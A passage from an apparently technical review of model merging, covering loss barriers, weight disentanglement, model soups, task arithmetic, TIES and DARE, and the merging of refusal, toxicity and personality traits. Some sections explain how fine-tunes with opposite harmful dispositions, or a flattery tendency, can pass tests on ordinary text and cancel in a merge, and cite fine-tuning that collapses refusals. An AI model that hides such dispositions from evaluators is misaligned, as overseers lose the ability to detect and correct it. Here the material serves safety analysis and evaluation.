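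The X-ray experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues suggested, though, that distance cannot be the whole explanation. The networks trained from scratch were 255 units apart and the fine-tunes 200. With the same μ, the limit on the barrier would be (255/200)², or about 1.6, times as high for the first pair, yet only that pair had a clear barrier. The loss between them must also have had a different shape. The curvature bound takes μ as given, so it doesn't explain why pretraining leads to a region with so little downward curvature.

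### The first-order account

One possible answer is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion. For a task vector τ, this gives the first-order approximation

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ

Here f(x; θ) is an output of the network for the input x, such as the score it assigns to one possible answer before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one number for each weight, the rate at which the output rises as that weight increases. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. If the network had only two weights, with a gradient of (3, −1) and a task vector of (0.2, 0.1), the output would rise by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

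If this were exact, averaging two siblings' weights would also average their outputs:

f(x; θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂) = ½f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) + ½f(x; θ₀ + τ₂)

The merged network would then produce the same scores as an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their scores. The usual losses for classifiers and language models are convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. There would be no barrier, and μ would be zero.

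The same gradients determine how training on one input affects the output for another. A small training step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). The neural tangent kernel is the table of these products for all pairs of inputs. If the first-order approximation holds throughout training, the kernel stays constant.

According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), this is proven for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train on a squared-error loss, but has only experimental support for pretrained language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but that the pattern of its entries stays very stable. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the base model already has.

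Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also point to earlier results in which fine-tuning a language model did not follow the first-order, or linear, approximation. They show that penalizing distance from the base model can keep training close to this approximation, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse at its new task.

### Testing the first-order account

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the approximation on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They wanted to explain task arithmetic, which changes a base model's skills by adding or subtracting task vectors. They fine-tuned CLIP models of three sizes on eight image tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits.

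The first-order formula, applied to each task vector, gave significantly lower accuracy than the real fine-tuned network for all three model sizes. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the models beyond the region where the approximation is accurate.

The nonlinear part of the change also helped when task vectors were combined. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight task vectors together, once in the real network and once in the linear formula. For the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4% in the real network and 57.1% in the formula.

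However, the linear version kept a larger share of the accuracy it had on each task alone. Its task vectors interfered with one another less, even though each was less useful. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic depends on the task vectors not interfering, which does not require the network to be linear.

### Weight disentanglement

They call this property weight disentanglement. Each task t has a task vector τₜ and a set of inputs Dₜ, and the sets do not overlap. The network is disentangled for these tasks if, for the strengths αₜ at which someone adds the vectors,

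f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to any of the tasks. On a car photograph, the combined model must therefore give the same output as the model with only the car vector. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, it must give the same output as the base model.

A network can be disentangled without being linear. Suppose its score on car photographs depends on the square of one weight, and its score on digits depends on the square of another. Neither score is linear in the weights, but changing one weight does not affect the other score. If both scores instead equal the sum of the two weights, the network is linear but not disentangled, because changing either weight changes both scores.

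Real networks are only partly disentangled. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the share of each task's inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the predicted class. The error is the sum of the two shares. If the digit vector changed 3% of the predictions on cars and the car vector changed 2% of those on digits, the error would be 0.05. In CLIP, the error was very small near the base model but grew when they added the vectors at more than full strength.

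Pretraining seems to create this property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that all started from the same random weights. The smallest network averaged 48.5% when trained on each task separately, but adding the eight task vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as before training. So a shared starting point without pretraining is not enough here either. Training from random weights usually moves a network further than fine-tuning does, so distance may also have contributed to the failure.

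#### Separate features for separate tasks

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that disentanglement comes from task-feature specialisation, in which different tasks rely on different internal features. Their proof uses the first-order approximation. Under it, adding the vector τⱼ leaves the outputs for another task t unchanged if

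τⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x in Dₜ

Suppose recognising cars and recognising digits use entirely separate features. Fine-tuning on digits then changes only the weights behind the digit features, while the output for a car photograph depends only on the weights behind the car features. Every term of the dot product therefore has at least one zero factor, so the tasks do not interfere.

Liu and colleagues also show that this separation would make the weight vectors behind the two sets of features perpendicular. In a pretrained CLIP model, they found that the angles between such vectors clustered sharply around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence by itself, because random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. They treat perpendicular vectors as a clue to disentanglement, not a cause of it, and acknowledge that real tasks often share features.

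Their intervention is better evidence. They added a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards being perpendicular. The resulting task vectors were also closer to perpendicular, and they merged better. But the penalty also controls the size of the updates, so the improvement may not come only from their angles.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, give a formula for the interference. In the first-order approximation, adding a task vector τ at strength α changes the outputs for another task by an average squared amount of

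α² · τᵀGτ

G is a table built from the gradients of the other task's outputs at the base model. A developer can compute it once and share it with others, who can use it to penalise interference when they train their own task vectors, without access to the original data. The full table would have a billion billion entries for a network with a billion weights, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with much smaller tables. In their experiments, the penalty strengthened disentanglement and made results less sensitive to α.

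Both 2026 explanations rely on the approximation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found inaccurate for ordinary CLIP fine-tunes. The explanations may be right about the main source of interference, but they do not fully explain why ordinary siblings can be merged.

### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the networks. They compared the features of a mixture, meaning the numbers that each layer passes on, with the same mixture of the two siblings' features. For siblings θᵢ and θⱼ and every layer ℓ, they found that

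f^(ℓ)(αθᵢ + (1−α)θⱼ) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θᵢ) + (1−α)f^(ℓ)(θⱼ)

They call this cross-task linearity because it held even for siblings fine-tuned on different tasks. In one experiment, they pretrained a network on handwritten digits and fine-tuned copies on digits rotated by different angles. In another, they pretrained and fine-tuned on separate groups of image classes. The two sides of the formula pointed in nearly the same direction and had nearly the same length. The siblings' features differed clearly from each other, so the match was not due to the siblings having nearly identical features.

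Cross-task linearity can hold even though the first-order account fails. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to predict a fine-tuned model from the base model's gradients alone, while Zhou and colleagues studied the models between two finished fine-tunes in weight space. Cross-task linearity is also only approximate. If it holds well at the output layer and the loss is convex in the outputs, the loss barrier between the two fine-tunes must be close to zero.

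Averaged features can also preserve skills. Zhou and colleagues took the features of two siblings at one layer, averaged them and fed them into the remaining layers of the base model. The resulting network could do both siblings' tasks, but when they fed in only one sibling's features, it could do only that sibling's task.

More pretraining strengthened cross-task linearity, as did fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less. So the siblings don't have to have learned similar things for their features to mix in this way.

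Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the approximation for a single output:

error ≤ α(1−α)λ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² / 2 + smaller terms

Here λ bounds the curvature of the output near the base model. At the midpoint, the main term is λ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²/8, which has the same form as the curvature bound on the loss. In the experiments, the measured error correlated strongly with this term.

They argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement. Their theorem splits the output into a separate term for each task vector, but as stated it does not show that each term vanishes outside its own task, which is the part of the definition that rules out interference. They leave a thorough study of large language models to future work.

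### Network width

In the infinite-width theory, where each layer has infinitely many neurons, each weight needs to change so little that the first-order approximation becomes exact. Width also has a more surprising effect in networks that share no training.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained image classifiers without putting their neurons in matching order. This fails at normal width, but the averages improved steadily as the networks became wider. With layers 16 or 32 times the normal width, an equal average of two networks was only about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging did little harm. Width may therefore explain part of the success that earlier researchers attributed to matching the neurons.

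Ito and colleagues explain this with a different formula from that of Zhou and colleagues. At layer ℓ of the mixture, the output is approximately

λ^ℓ · (output of the first network) + (1−λ)^ℓ · (output of the second network)

where λ is now the share of the first network in the mixture. At the midpoint of a three-layer network, this is the sum of the two outputs divided by 8, while a plain average would divide it by 2. The scores are smaller but rank the classes in the same order, so accuracy survives while the network becomes less confident. The loss barrier comes close to zero only after a correction that scales the scores back up.

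The shrinking happens because each network's weights hardly respond to the other network's features. Each layer of the mixture averages the two networks' weights, so it passes on about half of each network's signal and almost nothing else. This happens when each network uses only a few of the many directions available in a wide layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages networks to use few directions, and when Ito and colleagues weakened it, the effect disappeared.

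These were small networks on simple image tasks, not siblings or language models. But they show that a straight line can join two networks because their features hardly interact.

### Opposite dispositions in one basin

The first-order formula can also describe a disposition, such as how likely a model is to help when a prompt asks for something harmful. Suppose for simplicity that the model either helps or refuses. If p is the probability that it helps, the log-odds of helping are ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds mean that the model refuses more often than it helps.

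All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a base model with a billion weights has log-odds of −2 on this prompt, and that the gradient of the log-odds has a norm (length) of 10. Fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance of 0.5. The effect depends on the angle between this update and the gradient:

change in log-odds ≈ 10 × 0.5 × cos(angle)

| Update of norm 0.5 | Change in log-odds | New log-odds | Probability of a harmful answer |
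|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Along the gradient | +5 | +3 | 95% |
| Against the gradient | −5 | −7 | 0.1% |
| Random direction | about 0.0002 up or down | about −2 | 12% |

The random update does almost nothing because a random direction in a billion dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003, and 5 × 0.00003 is about 0.0002.

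The second and third rows describe two siblings with opposite dispositions. If one has the task vector τ and the other −τ, averaging their weights gives exactly the base model, with log-odds of −2, even if the first-order formula is not exact. Zhou and colleagues tested such pairs in real networks and found that their averaged features were close to those of the base model.

The two siblings are 1 unit apart. If μ is 0.4 for the loss on ordinary text, as in the first example, the barrier between them on that text is at most 0.05. If the gradients for ordinary text are perpendicular to τ, the first-order formula predicts no change in the models' scores on it. In the terms of Porrello and colleagues, τᵀGτ is zero when G comes from ordinary text. Both siblings and every mixture of them would then have the same loss on that text as the base model.

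Two siblings can therefore share a loss basin on ordinary text but have opposite dispositions, if that text does not test those dispositions. Weight disentanglement makes this easier because it lets fine-tuning change a network's behaviour on one kind of input with less effect on its behaviour on others. The more disentangled the weights are, the less a test on one kind of input can reveal about the rest.

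Even a barrier test on the harmful prompt itself would reveal little. If L is the probability of a harmful answer, its largest excess on the line between the siblings is only about 2.4 percentage points.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The first-order formula stays accurate over a distance of 0.5, although it failed for ordinary CLIP fine-tunes.
- Ordinary text has gradients nearly perpendicular to the update. If the two overlap, a test on ordinary text could detect some of the change.
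- Other harmful prompts have similar gradients. Otherwise, the update changes one answer and not a disposition. A second prompt with the same starting log-odds and gradient norm, whose gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the first, would move from −2 to +1, or from 12% to 73%.
- Fine-tuning actually moves the weights in such a direction. Training on harmful answers is likely to do so because it follows the gradients of those answers.

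When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples, refusals collapsed while scores in other subjects held steady. This gives some support to the second and fourth assumptions.

### What distance can guarantee

There is a real argument in the other direction. If a model's log-odds change smoothly with its weights, a sufficiently small move cannot change its behaviour much. Let K be the largest norm of the log-odds gradient anywhere between the base model and the fine-tune. Then

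|change in log-odds| ≤ K × distance

Unlike the first-order formula, this limit is exact. But with K = 10 and a distance of 0.5, it only guarantees log-odds between −7 and +3, or a probability between 0.1% and 95%. It guarantees that the probability of a harmful answer stays below 20% only if the fine-tune is within about 0.06 of the base model.

An evaluator would also need to know K for every relevant prompt and every point along the path. Using the highest value for all of them keeps the guarantee valid but makes it loose, because most updates have a much smaller effect than the worst update of the same length.

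Chen and colleagues derive a related guarantee for a smoothed model, which averages the behaviour of many copies with random noise in their weights. If the copies still perform well with a lot of noise, no fine-tuning within a certain distance can make the smoothed model much worse, even in the worst possible direction.

Guarantees that rely on noise also cover much shorter distances than the noise itself. Noise of 0.01 per weight moves a model with 7 billion weights by more than 800 units in total, but the noisy copies of two models overlap heavily only if the models are within about 0.01 units of each other. Beyond that distance, good performance under noise does little to rule out bad performance in the worst direction.

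The first-order formula gives a better reason than distance to expect siblings to behave alike. They start with the same dispositions, and fine-tuning changes a disposition only if the update overlaps with the gradient for that disposition. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the base model from the illustrative example on recipes, and the update has a cosine of 0.01 with the harmful prompt's gradient. An update of norm 0.5 would raise the probability of a harmful answer from 11.9% to 12.5%.

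How much real updates overlap has to be measured by experiment, and harmless-looking data can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which training a safety-trained language model for one pass through Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%.

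## Merging skills: averaging and task arithmetic

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as learning rate and training length. They keep the version that scores best on a validation set (examples held back for choosing between models) and discard the rest. Because siblings often have no barrier between them, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tried averaging the models' weights instead in *Model soups* (2022).

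### Model soups

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned models. A greedy soup adds them one at a time:

1. Rank the models by accuracy on the validation set and start with the best.
2. Average the models already in the soup with the next one on the list.
3. Keep the new model if this average scores at least as well on the validation set as the old one. Otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

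Suppose three models score 80%, 79% and 70% on the validation set. If the average of the top two scores 81%, the greedy soup includes the second model. If adding the third lowers the score to 78%, the greedy soup leaves it out. The greedy soup then scores 81%, while the uniform soup, which averages all three, scores 78%. A greedy soup cannot do worse than the best single model on the validation set, although it can on other data.

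Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of a CLIP model on ImageNet, with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and image alterations. They tested the fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on five datasets whose images differ from ImageNet's, including sketches and artistic renderings.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
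| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup beat the best single model on both measures and nearly matched the ensemble, which has to run every model. The uniform soup did best on the unfamiliar images but did worse than the best single model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between models fine-tuned with high learning rates. These models were also less accurate, so the greedy soup left them out. All 12 fine-tunes of ALIGN, a similar model from Google, were accurate, and even their uniform soup beat the best of them.

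The gains shrink when the single models are already very good. The greedy recipe chose 14 of 58 fine-tunes of a much larger image model. Their average scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the single model that did best on the validation set. On four text tasks, greedy soups of BERT and T5 models gained between 0 and 0.8 points. Unlike ensembles, soups did little to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

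Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for when a soup of two models does better than an ensemble of them:

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½α(1−α) · (V − C)

C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, the position on the line between the models. V measures how much the two models' scores disagree on the answers to which the soup gives high probability. If the loss curves upward, C is positive, which favours the soup. V always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the models are similar or the soup is confident. The formula assumes that the scores change almost linearly along the line, and it predicted the measured differences well once Wortsman and colleagues left out the highest learning rate.

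### Adding and subtracting skills

The models in a soup have all learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different tasks. They computed each model's task vector, combined the vectors into a new one, τ_new, and added it to the base model:

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ_new

The strength λ is a number that the developer chooses by testing on validation data. Ilharco and colleagues define three operations:

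- **Addition:** τ_new = τ_A + τ_B, to get a model that can do both tasks.
- **Subtraction:** τ_new = −τ_A, to remove a skill.
- **Analogy:** τ_new = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), for a task D that is to C as B is to A.

A hypothetical base model has three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 3.0). Fine-tuning it on translation gives (1.8, 2.1, 3.5), and fine-tuning it on arithmetic gives (0.8, 2.6, 2.7). The task vectors are τ_A = (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and τ_B = (−0.2, 0.6, −0.3). A third task has the vector τ_C = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4).

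| Operation | λ | τ_new | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of A and B | 1 | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | (1.6, 2.7, 3.2) |
| Addition of A and B | ½ | (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | (1.3, 2.35, 3.1) |
| Subtraction of A | 1 | (−0.8, −0.1, −0.5) | (0.2, 1.9, 2.5) |
| Analogy | 1 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.4) | (0.5, 2.7, 2.6) |

Adding the two vectors at half strength gives exactly the plain average of the two fine-tunes. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on language models for Thai and finance, gives the general rule. If the shares λᵢ add up to 1, then

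Σλᵢθᵢ = θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ

Averaging is therefore task arithmetic with strengths that sum to 1. An equal average of eight models gives each task vector a strength of 1/8, while task arithmetic can add all eight at 0.3, for a total of 2.4.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, then merged the resulting models. They divided a merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned only for that task. This ratio averaged 98.9% for merges of two models and 91.2% for the best merge of all eight.

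Subtraction worked too. For the largest CLIP model, subtracting a task's vector reduced accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding a random vector of the same size in each layer reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the task at 60.9%, so the loss of the skill came from the vector's direction, not its size.

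Combining task vectors by analogy helped less. For example, a developer may have Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. They can take the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, add the vector for modelling Yelp text and subtract the one for modelling Amazon text. With the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, while training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%. Across six such comparisons, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

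### Interference, TIES and DARE

In the three-weight example, fine-tuning on translation raises the third weight by 0.5 and fine-tuning on arithmetic lowers it by 0.3, so the two changes add up to only 0.2. Arithmetic also lowers the first weight slightly, which cancels part of the large increase from translation. Both are examples of interference. Opposite changes to a weight don't always harm a task, because harm depends on their effect on the model's outputs, and weight disentanglement concerns that effect. But many merging methods try to reduce conflicts in the weights, because this requires no data.

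TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, has three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the others to zero. Keeping two of the three gives (0.8, 0, 0.5) for translation and (0, 0.6, −0.3) for arithmetic.
2. **Choose signs.** Add up the remaining changes to each weight and take the sign of the total. The totals are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so all three signs are positive.
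3. **Average.** For each weight, average only the non-zero changes with the chosen sign. This gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.5).

At full strength, the merged model is (1.8, 2.6, 3.5). A plain average would have changed the base model by only (0.3, 0.35, 0.1). TIES keeps the large changes intact, but here it discards the change that fine-tuning on arithmetic made to the third weight. If the arithmetic skill depended on that change, TIES would make the merged model worse at arithmetic.

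DARE (Yu et al., 2024) sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). With p = ½, it might zero the third entry of the translation vector and the first entry of the arithmetic vector. Doubling the remaining entries gives (1.6, 0.2, 0) and (0, 1.2, −0.6). Adding their average, (0.8, 0.7, −0.3), to the pretrained weights gives the merged model's weights, (1.8, 2.7, 2.7).

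With three weights, the outcome depends heavily on chance. In a large network, each neuron adds up so many products that the random errors mostly cancel. Rescaling keeps every entry the same on average, since 0.8 becomes 1.6 half the time and 0 the other half. Two task vectors now both change a given weight with probability (1−p)², which is 25% for p = ½ and 1% for p = 0.9.

However, this means DARE leaves each task vector unchanged on average. If a network's outputs were linear in its weights, DARE followed by plain averaging would on average do no better than plain averaging alone. Any benefit must come from the network's nonlinearity or from a later step that treats conflicts between vectors differently. DARE+TIES adds such a step by applying TIES to the thinned vectors.

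These methods don't always improve on simple addition. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026), seven models, each fine-tuned for one language task, averaged 82.0 on their own tasks. Merging all seven lowered the average to 56.1 with plain averaging, 64.8 with TIES and 69.7 with task arithmetic. TIES beat task arithmetic on four of the seven tasks but scored much lower on others, such as recognising paraphrases, where it scored 43.4 against 70.1. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one text follows from another, all three merges scored below the original pretrained model.

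### How long the siblings train

Developers usually stop fine-tuning when validation loss is lowest. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, asked whether this is also the best time to stop when the models will be merged. They used LoRA to fine-tune three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They trained each model for five times the optimal number of steps, saved eight versions along the way, and merged the five models of each size at each stage.

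The loss barrier between pairs of models grew steadily with training, but its average stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal amount. Some pairs may have had higher barriers. In the usual language-model loss, a barrier of 0.35 lowers the typical probability of the correct next word by about 30%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the models remain in one basin and can still be merged. They suggest that LoRA's low-rank corrections keep the models there, but they did not run full fine-tuning for comparison.

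Whether models could still be merged after longer training depended on the method. Plain averaging worked best with models trained for less than the optimal time, and it lost 14 to 23 percentage points by five times the optimum. In mathematics, the plain average of the 4-billion-weight models fell from 64.8% at a quarter of the optimal time to 20.3% at five times the optimum, compared with 61.6% for the base model without fine-tuning. Over the same range, TIES rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7% at three times the optimum. A modest barrier therefore did not guarantee that the plain average kept the skill.

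The table shows average accuracy on the four domains other than safety, which is measured differently. Where there are two numbers, the first comes from merging models at their own optimum, and the second from using the best training time for each domain.

| Model | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1% | 33.2% | not measured on code |
| Separate fine-tunes | 32.5% | 42.2% | 59.2% |
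| Plain average | 20.6% / 23.6% | 33.5% / 40.5% | 48.1% / 54.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 28.7% / 30.9% | 39.6% / 43.7% | 58.2% / 62.3% |
| TIES | 28.6% / 31.1% | 36.5% / 39.5% | 51.1% / 59.8% |
| DARE+TIES | 28.1% / 29.1% | 34.7% / 37.0% | 51.5% / 55.1% |
| Greedy soup | 24.3% / 27.3% | 36.6% / 44.1% | 56.3% / 61.1% |

The second numbers are too favourable because they combine the best scores of different merged models. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend long training followed by TIES or DARE+TIES, which they say gives the best merged models at every size. But in their own results, task arithmetic and greedy soup did better at the two larger sizes. They also cite a 2025 finding by Horoi and colleagues that longer training harmed merges of CLIP and T5 models, even with TIES and DARE. The benefit of longer training may therefore be specific to this model family or its training recipe.

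Far more training can take a model out of the basin, so a common ancestor is not always enough for merging to work. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of a model and its descendants. They found no pronounced barrier during a long run of fine-tuning on mathematics. But they found severe barriers between the Qwen2.5 base models and Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made from them by further training on the scale of pretraining.

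### Model size and the number of models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the results of merging depend on scale. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and fine-tuned nine copies of each size, five on branches of mathematics and one each on code, physics, chemistry and biology. They then evaluated 10,866 merged models. For a base model with N weights and k merged fine-tunes, the average loss closely followed the formula

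loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

L∞(N) is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, A(N) is the size of the part of the loss that merging more models can remove, and b is a small correction.

The 1/k shape follows from how averaging affects variance. Each task vector consists of a part common to all the fine-tunes and a part that varies between them. Averaging k vectors leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by k. Where the loss curves upwards, this variance raises the expected loss by half the curvature times the variance, so the increase also falls as 1/k. If the increase is 0.10 for one model, it is 0.05 for two, 0.02 for five and about 0.011 for nine.

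Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first models merged. Six models gave over 90% of the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured with nine. On standard benchmarks with two Llama models, scores rose quickly up to about three fine-tunes and then levelled off.

Larger models had a lower loss after merging all nine fine-tunes, falling from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. But larger models also predict text better before merging, so this drop alone doesn't show that they merge more easily. A(N) is better evidence. It stayed flat or fell with size, so larger models needed no more fine-tunes, and sometimes fewer, to approach their limit. The choice of merging method also mattered less for larger models. With 32 billion weights and eight fine-tunes, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE differed by no more than about 2%.

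These results look more favourable than those of Ilharco and colleagues, who lost more of the specialists' accuracy when they merged eight tasks than when they merged two. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues score even a single fine-tune on all nine domains in their main comparison, so adding models covers more of the domains being tested. Their fine-tunes also had much in common, because one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions used to train them. Averaging preserves whatever the task vectors share, such as a way of laying out a solution, so less similar fine-tunes might merge less well.

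### Merging in released models

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its open-weight model with 111 billion weights, describes two rounds of merging. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model and fine-tuned separate experts from it for code, reasoning, safety and other skills. It merged these with a weighted average, trained new experts from the result on data about which answers people prefer, and merged those too. Cohere chose the weighting by hand and by search. It also tried task vectors and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but neither gave a significant improvement.

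Cohere found "collisions", in which one expert made the merged model worse at other experts' skills. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' data were enough to cause them. In response, Cohere included some data from other domains in each expert's training. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than how good each one was. The experts were therefore compatible partly because Cohere trained them to be, and not only because they started from the same model.

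OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses merging at an earlier stage. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the released model with 7 billion weights is the average of three copies that went through the last stage of pretraining separately. The versions with 13 and 32 billion weights are each the average of four copies, including one trained on three times as much data as the others. In tests on six data mixtures, averaging three copies trained on the data in different orders always matched or beat the best single copy.

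Developers also merge models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model made by merging three such fine-tunes of one model with SLERP. One was trained to follow instructions, one to call software functions and one for general use. The developers trained them separately because training one model on several of these goals at once had made it worse at following instructions.

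The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six saved versions from a single training run, rather than of separate fine-tunes. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying similar averages but releasing a single version, because the gains were small and came with trade-offs. Such averages smooth out noise within one run and are not evidence about separately trained models.

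### Differences that skill tests miss

The successful merges show that fine-tuning can put different skills in compatible directions near one base model. But the developers selected or adjusted what they merged, so the results don't show that any two fine-tunes of the same model are compatible. Greedy soups used 5 of 72 models in one case and 14 of 58 in another, Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ, and Cohere changed the experts' training until they merged well.

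Developers also select for the skills they test. In the experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, the two best CLIP models differed by only half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the other five datasets. The greedy recipe selects models only by their accuracy on the validation set, so differences in how they behave elsewhere don't affect which ones are included.

Opposite dispositions can also cancel in a merge, as they did for the siblings with task vectors τ and −τ. In the three-weight example, suppose both skills depend only on the first two weights, and a tendency to flatter users grows with the third. The average has a third weight of 3.1, close to the base model's 3.0, so the merged model would have both skills and flatter users about as much as the base model does. Testing it would not reveal that the two siblings had moved in opposite directions.

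Cohere merged experts in particular skills to make Command A, then trained the merged model further on its best data and on people's preferences. It writes that combining such experts does not guarantee that the result fits human preferences. Cohere also used this training to repair faults from the merging and to adjust tone and style. It reports that this final training did more than any other step to make the model's answers both safe and helpful.

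## Merging values: what happens to refusal, toxicity and personality

If two siblings with opposite dispositions average into a model that still writes fluent text, then siblings don't need to behave alike to be mergeable. In theory, siblings with task vectors τ and −τ meet this condition, because their average is the base model. Ilharco and colleagues made such a pair, although they were trying to remove bad behaviour from a language model.

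### Subtracting toxicity

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They used a classifier called Detoxify to rate the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each model, and checked fluency by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the usual language-model loss, so lower is better.

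| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Trained to increase loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |

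The models in the second and third rows lie on a straight line in weight space, on opposite sides of the original model. The original has a lower loss on Wikipedia text than either, so there is no barrier at that point. One of the two writes toxic text about 70 times as often as the other, but their losses on Wikipedia text differ by only about 0.02, so an evaluator who compared them only on that text could hardly tell them apart.

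The random vector had no effect on toxicity, which fits the theoretical example in which a random update barely changes a disposition. Fluency needs checking because the model in the last row produced no toxic texts, but its perplexity was above ten billion and it could no longer produce normal text.

The drop from 4.8% to 0.8% is from 48 texts to 8, as rated by a single classifier. Subtraction can also do more damage than it did here. Song and Zheng warn that strong subtraction often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while a cautious merge may not fix the safety problem.

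### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, examined many more points along such lines. They started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They made ten fine-tunes of it, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits, the standard dimensions of personality in psychology. A personality vector is the task vector of one of these fine-tunes.

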